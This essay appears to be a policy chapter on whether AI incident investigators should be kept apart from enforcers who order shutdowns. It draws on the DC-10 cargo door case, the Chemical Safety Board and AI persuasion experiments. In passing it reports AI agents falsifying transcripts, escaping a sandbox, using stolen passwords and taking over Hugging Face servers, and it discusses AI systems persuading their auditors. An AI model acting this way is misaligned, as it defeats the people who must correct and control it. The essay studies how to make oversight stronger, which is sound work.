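Some of what looks like bias in an investigator is knowledge of the case. An investigator who has spent three months reading an AI system's logs may know which transcripts the agents falsified and which alarming results came from a broken test. A newcomer would have to learn this from a summary, and could shut down a safe system or leave a dangerous one running. The more strictly an oversight body separates its investigators from whoever decides on a shutdown, the less the decision-maker can benefit from what the investigators know.

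It is also easier to hold one body responsible, because its head answers for both the investigation and the decision to act. With separate bodies, if the investigator warns about a system and the enforcer leaves it running, each can blame the other after a disaster. The investigator can say it gave a warning, and the enforcer can say the warning was too vague to act on.

Courts can check the decisions of a body that both investigates and punishes. In *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System*, Wils argued that the European Court of Human Rights had given no grounds for abandoning the Commission's combination of these roles. In *Menarini* (2011), one of the judgments he relied on, that court accepted a fine imposed by Italy's competition authority because the company could challenge it before a court with full powers of review. Court review is a good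 safeguard for fines, which a government can repay with interest, but a weaker one for shutdowns, because a developer whose model is off for a year while judges consider the case cannot get that year back.

Courts and separate enforcers also tend to see the evidence that investigators chose to collect. O'Brien's participants were biased partly in what they wanted to look for. If an agency never investigates the leaky server because it already suspects the model, a judge reading the file may be unable to tell what is missing. The developer can fill some gaps because it has the logs and a strong motive to find helpful evidence.

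The best test would compare how combined and separate bodies decide similar cases, using cases where later proof showed which decisions were right. Nobody seems to have done this. An agency's record of upholding its own complaints is a poor substitute, because a commission that upholds nearly all of them may be biased or may be careful to file only strong ones.

In an emergency, an agency may have to act before anyone has built much of a case. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly released its model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected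 that the bypass was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter to block the bypass.

Officials are unlikely to become attached to a case in three days, so if the shutdown order was a mistake, bias from building the case probably doesn't explain it. The risk of bias would have been greater if the same officials had kept the models off for months while gathering evidence, because they would then have had both a case and an earlier order to defend. A body that both investigates incidents and orders shutdowns is therefore easiest to justify for short emergency stops, with someone new deciding whether to extend them.

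## Is a divided arrangement harder for a developer or an AI system to persuade?

Investigators spend months building a case against the developer and hearing its engineers explain, in the developer's offices, why the case is weak. They can't avoid that contact, because the company has the logs, the staff and the system. An official who comes in only to decide whether a shutdown should continue doesn't have that history. A split arrangement might therefore keep the people most exposed to persuasion away from the decision.

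### How influence reaches an overseer

A developer's most obvious opportunity to persuade officials is a briefing. Its engineers know the system better than any official does, and without saying anything false they can choose which explanation to offer first, which past incident to compare this one with and which risks to leave until the end. Critics could correct a one-sided account if they were present. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models price regulation by an agency that might side with the industry, where advocacy groups can contest the agency's proposals at a hearing. Critics have fewer such chances in investigations of AI incidents, since much of the evidence is confidential and few outsiders could interpret it.

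A developer can also choose which logs an investigator reads or which tests the system takes. OpenAI, for example, chose the dates that outside researchers could examine after the Hugging Face breach. Selecting evidence may work better than arguing, because the investigator draws the conclusion herself instead of hearing an argument she could resist.

Long working contact can sway investigators more slowly. An investigator who shares a building, vocabulary and deadline with a developer's staff may start to find the staff's worries more reasonable than those of strangers. The online publication ProMarket describes "cultural capture", in which an industry sways regulators through prestige and information rather than campaign money or jobs. Its example is the financial regulators who, before the 2008 crisis, were in awe of the rich and clever people they met from Wall Street. AI companies could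 influence investigators in the same way, since they have plenty of prestige and most of the information.

Investigators of an AI incident can also question the system itself, for example about why it left its sandbox. The answer may be accurate, or it may be a plausible story that the system produced because its training rewarded reassuring answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

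In a split arrangement, the investigators face all of this persuasion and the enforcer might see only their report. But a developer can still contact the enforcer directly. The NTSB works with manufacturers through its party system, yet the FAA was at least as close to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. An enforcer that also licensed AI systems would have a similar relationship with developers. Even in a combined body, the head could refuse private briefings and decide from a written file. Most of the protection comes from rules about contact, which separate offices and staff only make easier to follow.

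### A report that looks neutral

Separating investigation from enforcement can make a developer more persuasive if the investigator is persuaded first and unintentionally passes that influence on. Suppose forty minutes are missing from a system's logs, and the developer's engineers blame a faulty clock. The investigator has worked with them for weeks and finds this plausible, so she reports that a clock fault caused the gap. The enforcer then reads the explanation as a government finding, and may question it less than if the developer had made the claim directly.

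The investigator could reduce the problem by attaching the raw logs and stating who supplied each explanation and whether anyone checked it. This would help less with omissions, for example if the developer had convinced her that a server was not worth examining.

Whether two bodies are harder to persuade than one depends on how their decisions are combined. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of misleading any one body about a dangerous system, and each body decides independently. If the system may run only when both agree that it is safe, the chance of a wrongful clearance falls to 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If a shutdown requires both a recommendation from the investigator and an order from the enforcer, the developer needs to mislead only one of them, and its chance rises to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). For a competitor with the same 30% chance of misleading each body into stopping a safe system, the chance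 of success would be 51% under the first rule and 9% under the second.

American aviation is somewhere between the two. The FAA can ground an aircraft without waiting for the NTSB, so a manufacturer always has to persuade the FAA, and a critical NTSB report makes that harder. The bodies are also unlikely to judge independently in practice. If the enforcer adopts the investigator's view, the developer's chance goes back to 30%, the same as with a single body.

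### A test designed to persuade

Even a rational overseer who knows that a developer designed a test to sway her can clear more systems than she would with full information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses forensic tests and witnesses to convince a judge, and the example also applies to a developer that designs a safety test.

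Suppose the developer and the overseer agree before any test that a system has a 0.3 probability of being safe. The overseer will let it run if the test raises that probability to at least 0.5. The developer wants the system cleared whether or not it is safe. The overseer stops the system if there is no test. With a perfect test, she clears it only when it is safe, which is 30% of the time.

The developer can do better with a flawed test. It designs one that every safe system passes, and that a dangerous system passes with probability 3/7 and fails with probability 4/7. Out of 100 such systems, the results would on average be:

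| | Passes and runs | Fails and stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Dangerous | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the overseer sees a pass, she works out the probability that the system is safe:

0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

This just reaches her threshold, so she clears the system. The developer gets clearance 60% of the time, although both sides know that only 30% of these systems are safe.

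The 3/7 comes from the threshold of 0.5, at which the overseer will tolerate one dangerous system for every safe one among those that pass. There are 30 safe systems, so the developer can let through 30 of the 70 dangerous ones, or 3/7. If it let through any more, a pass would no longer convince the overseer, which would then stop every system. More generally, the developer's best chance of a clearance is the starting probability divided by the threshold, as long as the starting probability is smaller.

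The overseer knows that half the systems she clears are dangerous, so nobody has deceived her. But the developer's test has not made her right more often. If she had stopped all 100 systems without testing them, she would have been right about 70. With the test, she is right about the 40 she stops and 30 of the 60 she clears, which is also 70. Instead of stopping 30 safe systems, she now lets 30 dangerous ones run.

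A threshold of 0.5 treats those two mistakes as equally bad. An overseer who thought running a dangerous system was nine times worse than stopping a safe one would require a 0.9 probability that the system is safe, and the developer's best chance would fall from 60% to 33%. In Robertson's version of the courtroom example, the judge especially dreads a wrongful conviction, and the prosecutor's persuasion is also less effective. An overseer can therefore protect herself considerably by being stricter, though she will also stop more safe systems if the evidence is poor.

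Other assumptions are less realistic. In the model, the developer can choose a test with exactly the error rate it wants, which no real developer could do. The model also assumes that the developer must report the full result and that the overseer understands how the test works and calculates correctly. A real developer might run ten tests and report the best one, and a real overseer might not realise how easy the test was. The 60% therefore illustrates how selection works and does not predict how often developers would succeed.

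In this model, a second body that sees the same result and applies the same threshold will reach the same decision, so adding it changes nothing. A second test might help. If the enforcer had its own test that never failed a safe system and caught half of the dangerous ones, it would catch 15 of the 30 dangerous systems that passed the developer's test. That would leave 45 systems running, 30 of them safe.

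But a developer that knew about the enforcer's test could make its own test easier. If it let 60 of the 70 dangerous systems through, the enforcer would catch 30 of them, and 30 safe and 30 dangerous systems would run as before. The enforcer's test reduces the number of dangerous systems that run only if the developer cannot predict it or if it catches more than 4/7 of all dangerous systems. If it caught 80%, at most 14 would get through, even if the developer's test passed everything. An overseer therefore gains more from running strong or unexpected tests of its own than from having a second official read the developer's results, and a combined body could run such tests too.

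### Dividing regulators to resist collusion

Economists have also studied officials who are dishonest rather than mistaken. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled regulators who might hide what they know about a company in return for a share of its gains. They showed that such deals can do less damage when several regulators divide the tasks and the means of monitoring the company.

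The result depends on each regulator not knowing what the other has found. Suppose a developer has two hidden faults, A and B. Keeping A secret is worth $10 million to the developer if B also stays secret, but only $4 million if B comes out, because the government would then restrict the system anyway. A regulator who has found A does not know whether her counterpart has found B, so if she wants to be certain that the developer will pay for her silence, she can ask for no more than $4 million. A single regulator who had looked for both faults would know that B was still secret and could ask for the full $10 million. The government can therefore keep separate regulators honest with smaller rewards.

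Laffont and Martimort note that this works only if the regulators stick to offers the company will accept whatever the rest of the evidence shows. A regulator willing to risk a refusal could ask for more.

Applied to AI, the model supports having two bodies that each observe part of the developer's conduct. It fits poorly if an investigator collects all the evidence and an enforcer collects none, because the enforcer would have no information of its own that might expose a deal to hide fault A. The model also assumes that officials know they are doing something wrong. It therefore applies poorly to an honest investigator who accepts a bad explanation, because she is not asking for a bribe that separation could reduce.

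*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that moving from one regulator to two reduces what a company gains from its private information but also makes the outcome less efficient. For AI, the equivalent loss might be that useful systems stay off longer than they should while each body guards against being exploited.

### Who really makes the decision?

The official who signs a shutdown order may not be the one who effectively decides on it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who knows little about the options will usually approve an informed subordinate's proposal if the two want roughly the same thing.

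Suppose an enforcer forms its own well-informed view in one case out of ten, and the investigator does so in eight out of ten. If these are independent, the enforcer will rely on an informed investigator in 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8). In most cases, then, the investigator effectively decides whether the system keeps running, regardless of who has the legal authority to order a shutdown.

Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates gain real authority when they answer to several superiors, or when their superiors are overloaded or have to decide urgently. Overload and urgency would both be common after a serious AI incident. An enforcer with ten thousand pages of logs and a day to decide will follow the investigator's summary. If the investigator relied on the developer to explain the logs, the developer may have considerable real authority over its own shutdown.

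An enforcer can recover some control by hiring technical staff who can read the logs and run tests. But investigators may look less hard for causes if they expect the enforcer to redo all their work. Subordinates take more initiative when they have more real authority, because their work is more likely to affect the outcome. Independence might offset this, since investigators in a separate body do not work for the enforcer and can publish findings that it ignores.

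The head of a combined body also depends on better-informed staff, but she can walk down the corridor and ask them how they know the clock was faulty. An enforcer in another agency might have to send a letter.

### When supervisors identify with an industry

Officials may favour a company without anyone bribing them or even presenting an argument, because they have come to identify with its people. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, surveyed 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority. They measured how strongly the supervisors identified with the financial sector by asking, for example, whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult. The average was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most supervisors did not identify with it strongly.

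Supervisors who had worked longer in the sector before joining the regulator tended to identify more with the sector. Those who identified with it more rated their own performance slightly lower. Supervisors one standard deviation higher on identification rated their performance 0.17 standard deviations lower on average, after controlling for several other factors. This link between identification and performance disappeared among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession.

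This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence of capture. The supervisors rated their own performance, and a supervisor who has become too friendly with banks may not notice, although the researchers asked them to imagine how their boss would rate them. The simple correlation between identification and performance was only −0.05, so the result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Veltrop and other researchers later ran an experiment and a survey at two Dutch supervisory agencies and found that identifying with the sector led to more lenient supervision, which is closer to what an AI oversight body would worry about. Veltrop and de Haan also cite a study of the US Federal Communications Commission between 1955 and 1974, which found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more throughout their time in office.

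The survey evidence is mixed on whether long contact makes matters worse. Veltrop and de Haan argue that rotating staff would do little good because identification does not depend on how long someone has been a supervisor. Yet their own regression shows a small positive link between identification and time as a supervisor (0.14). They surveyed each person only once, so they could not see whether anyone's loyalties changed, and rotation might still help a little.

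A split does not solve the problem if both bodies recruit from the same companies. About half of Dutch financial supervisors came from the industry, and an AI oversight body would probably need to hire many of its experts from a handful of developers. Excluding former employees would keep out their loyalties but also their knowledge. The finding about professional identity is a better argument for a specialist investigator, because people whose only job is to explain accidents may identify more strongly with their profession than people who also license systems, negotiate with companies and collect fines.

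### Experiments on AI persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how well AI models persuade members of the public, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it. Those who talked with the typical version of the persuasive AI moved 9.4 points further towards the statement than those who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

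Models were most persuasive when they gave facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to provide information were 27% more persuasive than models told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Of 466,769 checkable claims, 19% were inaccurate, but the share rose to 29.7% in the most persuasive combinations. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model that was told to make things up made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations probably produced more errors because the models ran short of true things to say.

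The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much it protects an enforcer to read an AI system's arguments instead of talking to it. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5, so a written message kept about two thirds of the effect. An investigator's report should weaken the AI system's influence further if it also includes opposing evidence, but it might strengthen that influence if the enforcer trusts the investigator more than the AI system.

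In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers from one firm. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average amount given per person by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, while talking to canvassers from the same firm increased it by about 7 pence.

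The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

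An overseer has to act, and changing someone's opinion does not always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured effects on both opinions and actions, and found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the two effects can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at producing political action. We therefore cannot use a ten-point change in an official's opinion of a system to predict how much more likely she is to leave it running.

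People's resistance to persuasion may also depend on whether they meant to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could work the subject into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by only 0.034 of a standard deviation. A single conversation with an AI that argued openly moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

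One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to encourage it, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned it. Earlier in the study, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Those conversations moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and much of the effect remained three weeks later.

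### From the public to trained officials

An investigator who questions an AI system about an incident raises the subject and may stay on it for days. Her position is closer to that of people who had an open conversation about basic income, or who were paid to discuss social media, than to that of people whose chatbot slipped an argument into a holiday plan. The weak effect of stealth persuasion is more reassuring about officials who use AI to arrange travel than about officials who ask one AI system to summarise the logs of another.

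Unlike the participants, officials have documents, colleagues and more than a few minutes, and they may have to defend their conclusions in court. Many persuasive claims in the experiments were false, and checking them could have shown this. But an official with 37 claims to check after every conversation will need a lot of help, and the developer may have the only records that could settle some of them.

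Knowledge alone may not protect them much. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The better-informed participants were not specialists, so the gap might be smaller for someone who had studied AI systems for years. It might also be larger, because few people have firm opinions about a new model's behaviour, while many have had years to form them about taxes or immigration.

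Training looks more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants played the part of a language model being trained, to learn how such systems work. This made the odds that an AI would persuade them 42% lower, though the result was only just statistically significant. Participants' prior expertise in AI made no clear difference. An oversight body might therefore do better to give its staff specific training than to assume that engineers are immune to persuasion.

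The effect of persuasion also depends on the overseer's initial estimate. In the earlier example, an overseer who put the probability of safety at 0.48 would need only a little persuasion to reach 0.5, while one who put it at 0.2 would probably stop the system even if it argued its case very well. AI persuasion is most dangerous in close cases, which are also the ones where an overseer is most likely to want to hear the system's explanation.

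Delay could help. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If an enforcer can safely keep a system off for a few weeks, its own staff may become less convinced by what the system told them. But an investigator who writes her report the day after the interview records her opinion while the effect is strongest, and the enforcer then reads it for the first time. It would be safer for her to write down her view of the evidence before she questions the system, and to explain any later changes in the report.

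None of these experiments gave participants logs to check or had one person draw conclusions for someone else to act on. They show that AI can persuade people, but not whether splitting an oversight body would reduce the effect. They do suggest that either kind of body could guard against persuasion by making the AI system answer in writing, briefly and slowly enough for someone to check each claim. That would remove much of the system's advantage over a human advocate, but the coached debaters still moved people by nearly ten points without that advantage.

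## What is lost when the investigator cannot order a stop?

Even if a split protects decisions from bias and persuasion, an investigator who finds a danger has to get someone else to act. In June 1972 the NTSB took 11 days to agree on a remedy for a faulty cargo door on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a new airliner. The FAA did not order airlines to change the door until March 1974, three days after another DC-10 lost its cargo door and crashed near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

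### The DC-10's cargo door

Air pressure inside an airliner usually holds its passenger doors shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards to save room in the hold, so latches had to hold them against the pressure. An electric motor closed the latches. A worker then pulled down a handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. The handle was meant to jam if the latches had not closed fully, because the pins would not fit. The vent door would then stay open and keep the aircraft from building up pressure.

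On 12 June 1972 a worker in Detroit could not close the handle on the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10, so he forced it with his knee, which left the vent door crooked. He showed a mechanic, who let the aircraft leave. The cockpit warning light stayed off. Five minutes after take-off, at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario, the cargo door blew off. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed down part of the floor, which carried the cables that controlled the tail and one of the three engines. The captain lost the use of the rudder and that engine but landed safely back at Detroit. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973).

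Before the Windsor accident, FAA inspectors knew that a cargo hatch had blown off during certification tests in 1970, and the agency had ordered a correction, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. Two weeks before the accident, after three airlines reported trouble with the latch motors, McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin recommending that airlines install heavier wiring. American was not required to make the change and had not yet done so.

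NTSB investigators watched tests at the factory and learned that a force of about 120 pounds would close the handle with the pins out of place. The same force bent a tube far enough to turn off the warning light. In *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), adopted on 23 June and published on 6 July, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a lock that made it "physically impossible" to close the handle and vent door unless the pins were in place. It also asked the FAA to require vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that the floor would be more likely to survive the loss of a door.

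The head of the FAA, John Shaffer, replied the next day. He wrote that airlines were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the changes described in two of the manufacturer's bulletins within 300 hours. He added that complete venting might not be feasible. The FAA would consider the Board's recommendations as it decided what else to do, but Shaffer did not promise to order anything.

The FAA had drafted an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe aircraft. McDonnell Douglas proposed instead to ask airlines to make the changes through its own service bulletins, and the FAA agreed. The FAA now describes this arrangement as unprecedented for such an urgent and serious safety problem, and Time called it "a gentleman's agreement". In February 1973 the NTSB wrote again to say that even partial venting would help.

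On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris for London. At about 11,000 feet its rear cargo door opened and the floor collapsed, this time severing all the control cables to the tail elevators. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later. One of McDonnell Douglas's bulletins had called for a plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. The plate was missing, although three inspectors had signed records indicating that the company had fitted it before delivery, according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*. The worker who closed the door in Paris recalled no difficulty, and tests showed that, with locking parts as badly adjusted as that aircraft's, the vent door would close without much force.

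The FAA issued its directive on 6 March. On 22 March, in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), the NTSB called this the FAA's first mandatory action on the door and complained that it still did not make a false closure physically impossible. Since October 1973, McDonnell Douglas had been offering airlines a redesigned lock that would do so. The FAA made that lock compulsory, also on 22 March, and in 1975 ordered changes to the floors of the DC-10 and other wide-body airliners.

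### Would the power to give orders have prevented the crash?

French investigators criticised the FAA for not using a directive after Windsor. They recommended that regulators use one whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions". The FAA doubts that a directive would have saved the Turkish aircraft, because the aircraft's records already showed, wrongly, that the manufacturer had made the changes.

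This is a fair objection to an order that only made the manufacturer's bulletins compulsory, but the NTSB had also asked for vents. If the FAA had required them, the floor might have held when the door opened, even without the plate. However, the factory's inspectors had signed for a missing plate, and they might also have signed for missing vents.

The NTSB did not ask the FAA to ground the DC-10 in 1972, and it set no deadline for either change. Even with the power to order shutdowns, it might therefore have left the aircraft flying. It would probably have ordered the stronger lock, because it was still asking for one 20 months later.

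The two jobs could also be combined by letting the regulator investigate accidents itself, but the DC-10 case doesn't support this. The FAA already had the evidence, the power to act and a draft order. If the FAA, which had certified the DC-10, had also run the investigation, it would have decided what the public learned about the door, and the French investigators might have had no published recommendations to compare with what the FAA did.

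The order of events points more to persuasion than to defensive bias. If the FAA had been intent on protecting its certification of the DC-10, it would have had little reason to draft an emergency order against the aircraft. It changed course after McDonnell Douglas offered an alternative. The company was then competing with Boeing and Lockheed for wide-body sales, and an order could have harmed the DC-10's reputation. Persuasion and bias could both have played a part, since it is easier to accept a company's reassurance about something one has already approved.

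A later warning about a door also failed to produce a prompt remedy, after a cargo door opened on a Pan Am Boeing 747 in 1987. In February 1989, a United Airlines 747 lost its forward cargo door after leaving Honolulu, and nine passengers were sucked out and killed. The NTSB listed Boeing's and the FAA's failure to take timely corrective action after the Pan Am incident as a contributing cause.

The CSB has had similar trouble. In November 2026 it renewed a warning about chemical plants that lack remote isolation equipment, which lets workers shut off a leak from a safe distance. It had linked the lack of this equipment to three disasters in 2019, and its recommendations to EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

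### Investigations that take years, incidents that take hours

The NTSB aims to finish an investigation in one to two years. The Windsor investigation took eight and a half months, and in that case the aircraft landed and everyone on board could describe what had happened. CSB investigations can take longer. In October 2022, the board published its final report on a June 2019 explosion at a Philadelphia refinery.

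The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but they could replace each failed approach faster than a human attacker could. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that the agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

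No investigator could explain an incident in 13 hours, whatever its powers. The power to order a shutdown would also have been little use during the attack, because OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The better opportunity came on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff detected agents scanning the company's network and decided to let the run continue. An enforcer that heard about the scanning that day would have had 12 days to act.

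When investigation and enforcement are split, the enforcer can still act quickly in an emergency because it does not have to wait for the investigator to finish. US law allows the head of the FAA to issue an order immediately, without notice, when an emergency requires it. The EPA can issue an emergency order when air pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger, but the order lapses after 60 days unless the agency goes to court. OSHA has less power and has to ask a federal court to close a site where its inspectors find workers in imminent danger.

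An investigator can also speed things up by issuing an urgent recommendation, which the NTSB can do at any point in an investigation. In 1972 the Board reached its recommendations on the DC-10 in 11 days and sent them 13 days later, but then waited 20 months for an order. The delay that mattered came after the Board had found the danger, so a faster investigation would not have shortened it.

An unfinished investigation can give an enforcer a reason to wait. Shaffer wrote in July 1972 that the FAA was considering further changes "as part of a continued investigation effort". An AI developer could likewise argue that nobody should switch off a valuable system until the official investigators have reported. This assumes that deciding to stop a system requires the same evidence as explaining the incident.

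### Stopping, explaining and restarting

Ordering a stop usually requires less certainty than naming the cause of an incident. An overseer who clears a system only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe has to stop it when the chance of danger is above 10%. An investigator who named causes with only 10% confidence would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The Windsor investigation shows that a danger can be clear before its cause is. When the NTSB made its recommendations, it did not yet know why the latches had failed to close. It later blamed low voltage to the motor. But it already knew that a worker could force the handle and that an aircraft could then take off with its door unlocked, and its proposed remedy would work whatever had stopped the latches. An enforcer might likewise learn that an AI agent has left its sandbox and is using stolen passwords. That evidence could justify a stop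 even if the enforcer did not yet know whether the agent was trying to get the answers to a test or had received an impossible task.

OpenAI needed to understand far more about how agents had been using its compromised server to restart its cyber evaluations safely than it had needed to take the server offline. In July 2026 it resumed the evaluations two days after the shutdown, before the managers in charge had that understanding, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

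The DC-10 bulletins had a similar defect. They offered a quick repair, and while it was under way the FAA put off the more basic change that the NTSB wanted. An emergency measure can be dangerous if people treat it as the solution. So an enforcer that can act before an investigation ends still needs the investigator's findings to decide when, and on what conditions, to lift the order.

A combined body has a practical advantage because its investigators can tell the person who issued the shutdown order that a proposed repair has missed the cause, and she can keep the system off. A separate investigator has to persuade the enforcer, and customers may be pressing the enforcer to let the system run again. The two bodies also have to agree on what a shutdown means. Investigators may need to run the model in a secure setting to reproduce what it did, so an order that made the developer delete the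 model could destroy the best evidence. A combined body would be less likely to make that mistake, although two bodies could avoid it by agreeing in advance that developers must preserve the model and its logs.

### Attempts to abolish the Chemical Safety Board

An investigator that cannot order a shutdown may also be easy to abolish. Few people depend on its decisions from day to day, and nobody can point to the accidents it has prevented.

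By January 2026, the White House under President Trump had proposed closing the CSB in five budget requests since 2017, and Congress had refused every time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House wanted the board's funding "permanently canceled" by 30 September 2026. The board itself requested zero dollars, according to The Spokesman-Review, but Congress gave it $14 million.

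The administration again proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) for 2027. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* gives only one reason, that closure would help to "streamline functions across government". Elsewhere, the White House argued that the CSB duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* reports that Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replied with the original argument for creating the board, that enforcers tend to miss causes that break no rule, such as fatigue and poor maintenance. At the time, the board was investigating a chemical leak in West Virginia that had killed two workers. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that on 26 May 2026, with the proposal still before Congress, a chemical tank collapsed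 at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people.

An early House bill would have cut the CSB's funding to $8 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The version the committee approved in June kept the board's funding level. By August both chambers had passed temporary measures that would fund agencies at 2026 levels into December but had not agreed on a single text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The board was still issuing warnings in late November 2026.

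So the board is vulnerable, but it has some unexpected defenders. Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog* described opposition to the plan from the industry that the board investigates. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, has long supported the board. A chemical company can learn from the board's account of a rival's explosion without fearing that the board will fine it next. An investigator's lack of power may therefore win it support as well as make it vulnerable, and an AI investigator might gain support from developers for the same reason. Developers might withdraw that support if the investigator began recommending shutdowns that an enforcer carried out.

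Enforcers have faced cuts too. The White House asked Congress to cut EPA's funding by 52% for 2027, and the House committee approved a cut of 20% while sparing the CSB. The 2026 proposal would have taken about $50 million and 223 full-time posts from OSHA, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*. But the White House wanted only to shrink EPA and OSHA, while it wanted to abolish the CSB. Closing EPA would leave nobody to issue permits that companies need, whereas a chemical plant can operate without the CSB. That gives an enforcer some protection, but it could survive and keep issuing permits while rarely stopping anyone.

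### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board fared worse than the CSB. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to study major cyberattacks, much as the NTSB studies crashes. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and government officials and outside experts served on it part-time. Its subjects included a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$ and a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email systems.

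In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members along with those of its other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into large American telecommunications companies. One dismissed member said the review was at an early stage and that the board had taken a few years to settle on how to investigate. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a former member expected that any replacements would have to start from scratch. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the investigation as derailed.

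The board's critics had reasonable complaints. The board could not subpoena witnesses or documents, so it relied on companies to cooperate and could not be sure what they had left out. Some of its members also worked in the industry they examined. Chris Krebs, who had resigned from the board two days before the change of administration, was an executive at the security company SentinelOne, according to Gizmodo. A security executive may know a great deal about an attack, but may also compete with the company under review or hope to sell to it. The NTSB has a similar problem with the manufacturers that help it gather facts, but it does not let them vote on the cause.

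None of these weaknesses follows from separating investigation from enforcement. Congress could have given the board full-time staff, subpoena power and a basis in statute without giving it the power to issue orders. The CSB has all three, and they help explain why it survived several attempts to close it, while a single department could remove all of the cyber board's members in a day.

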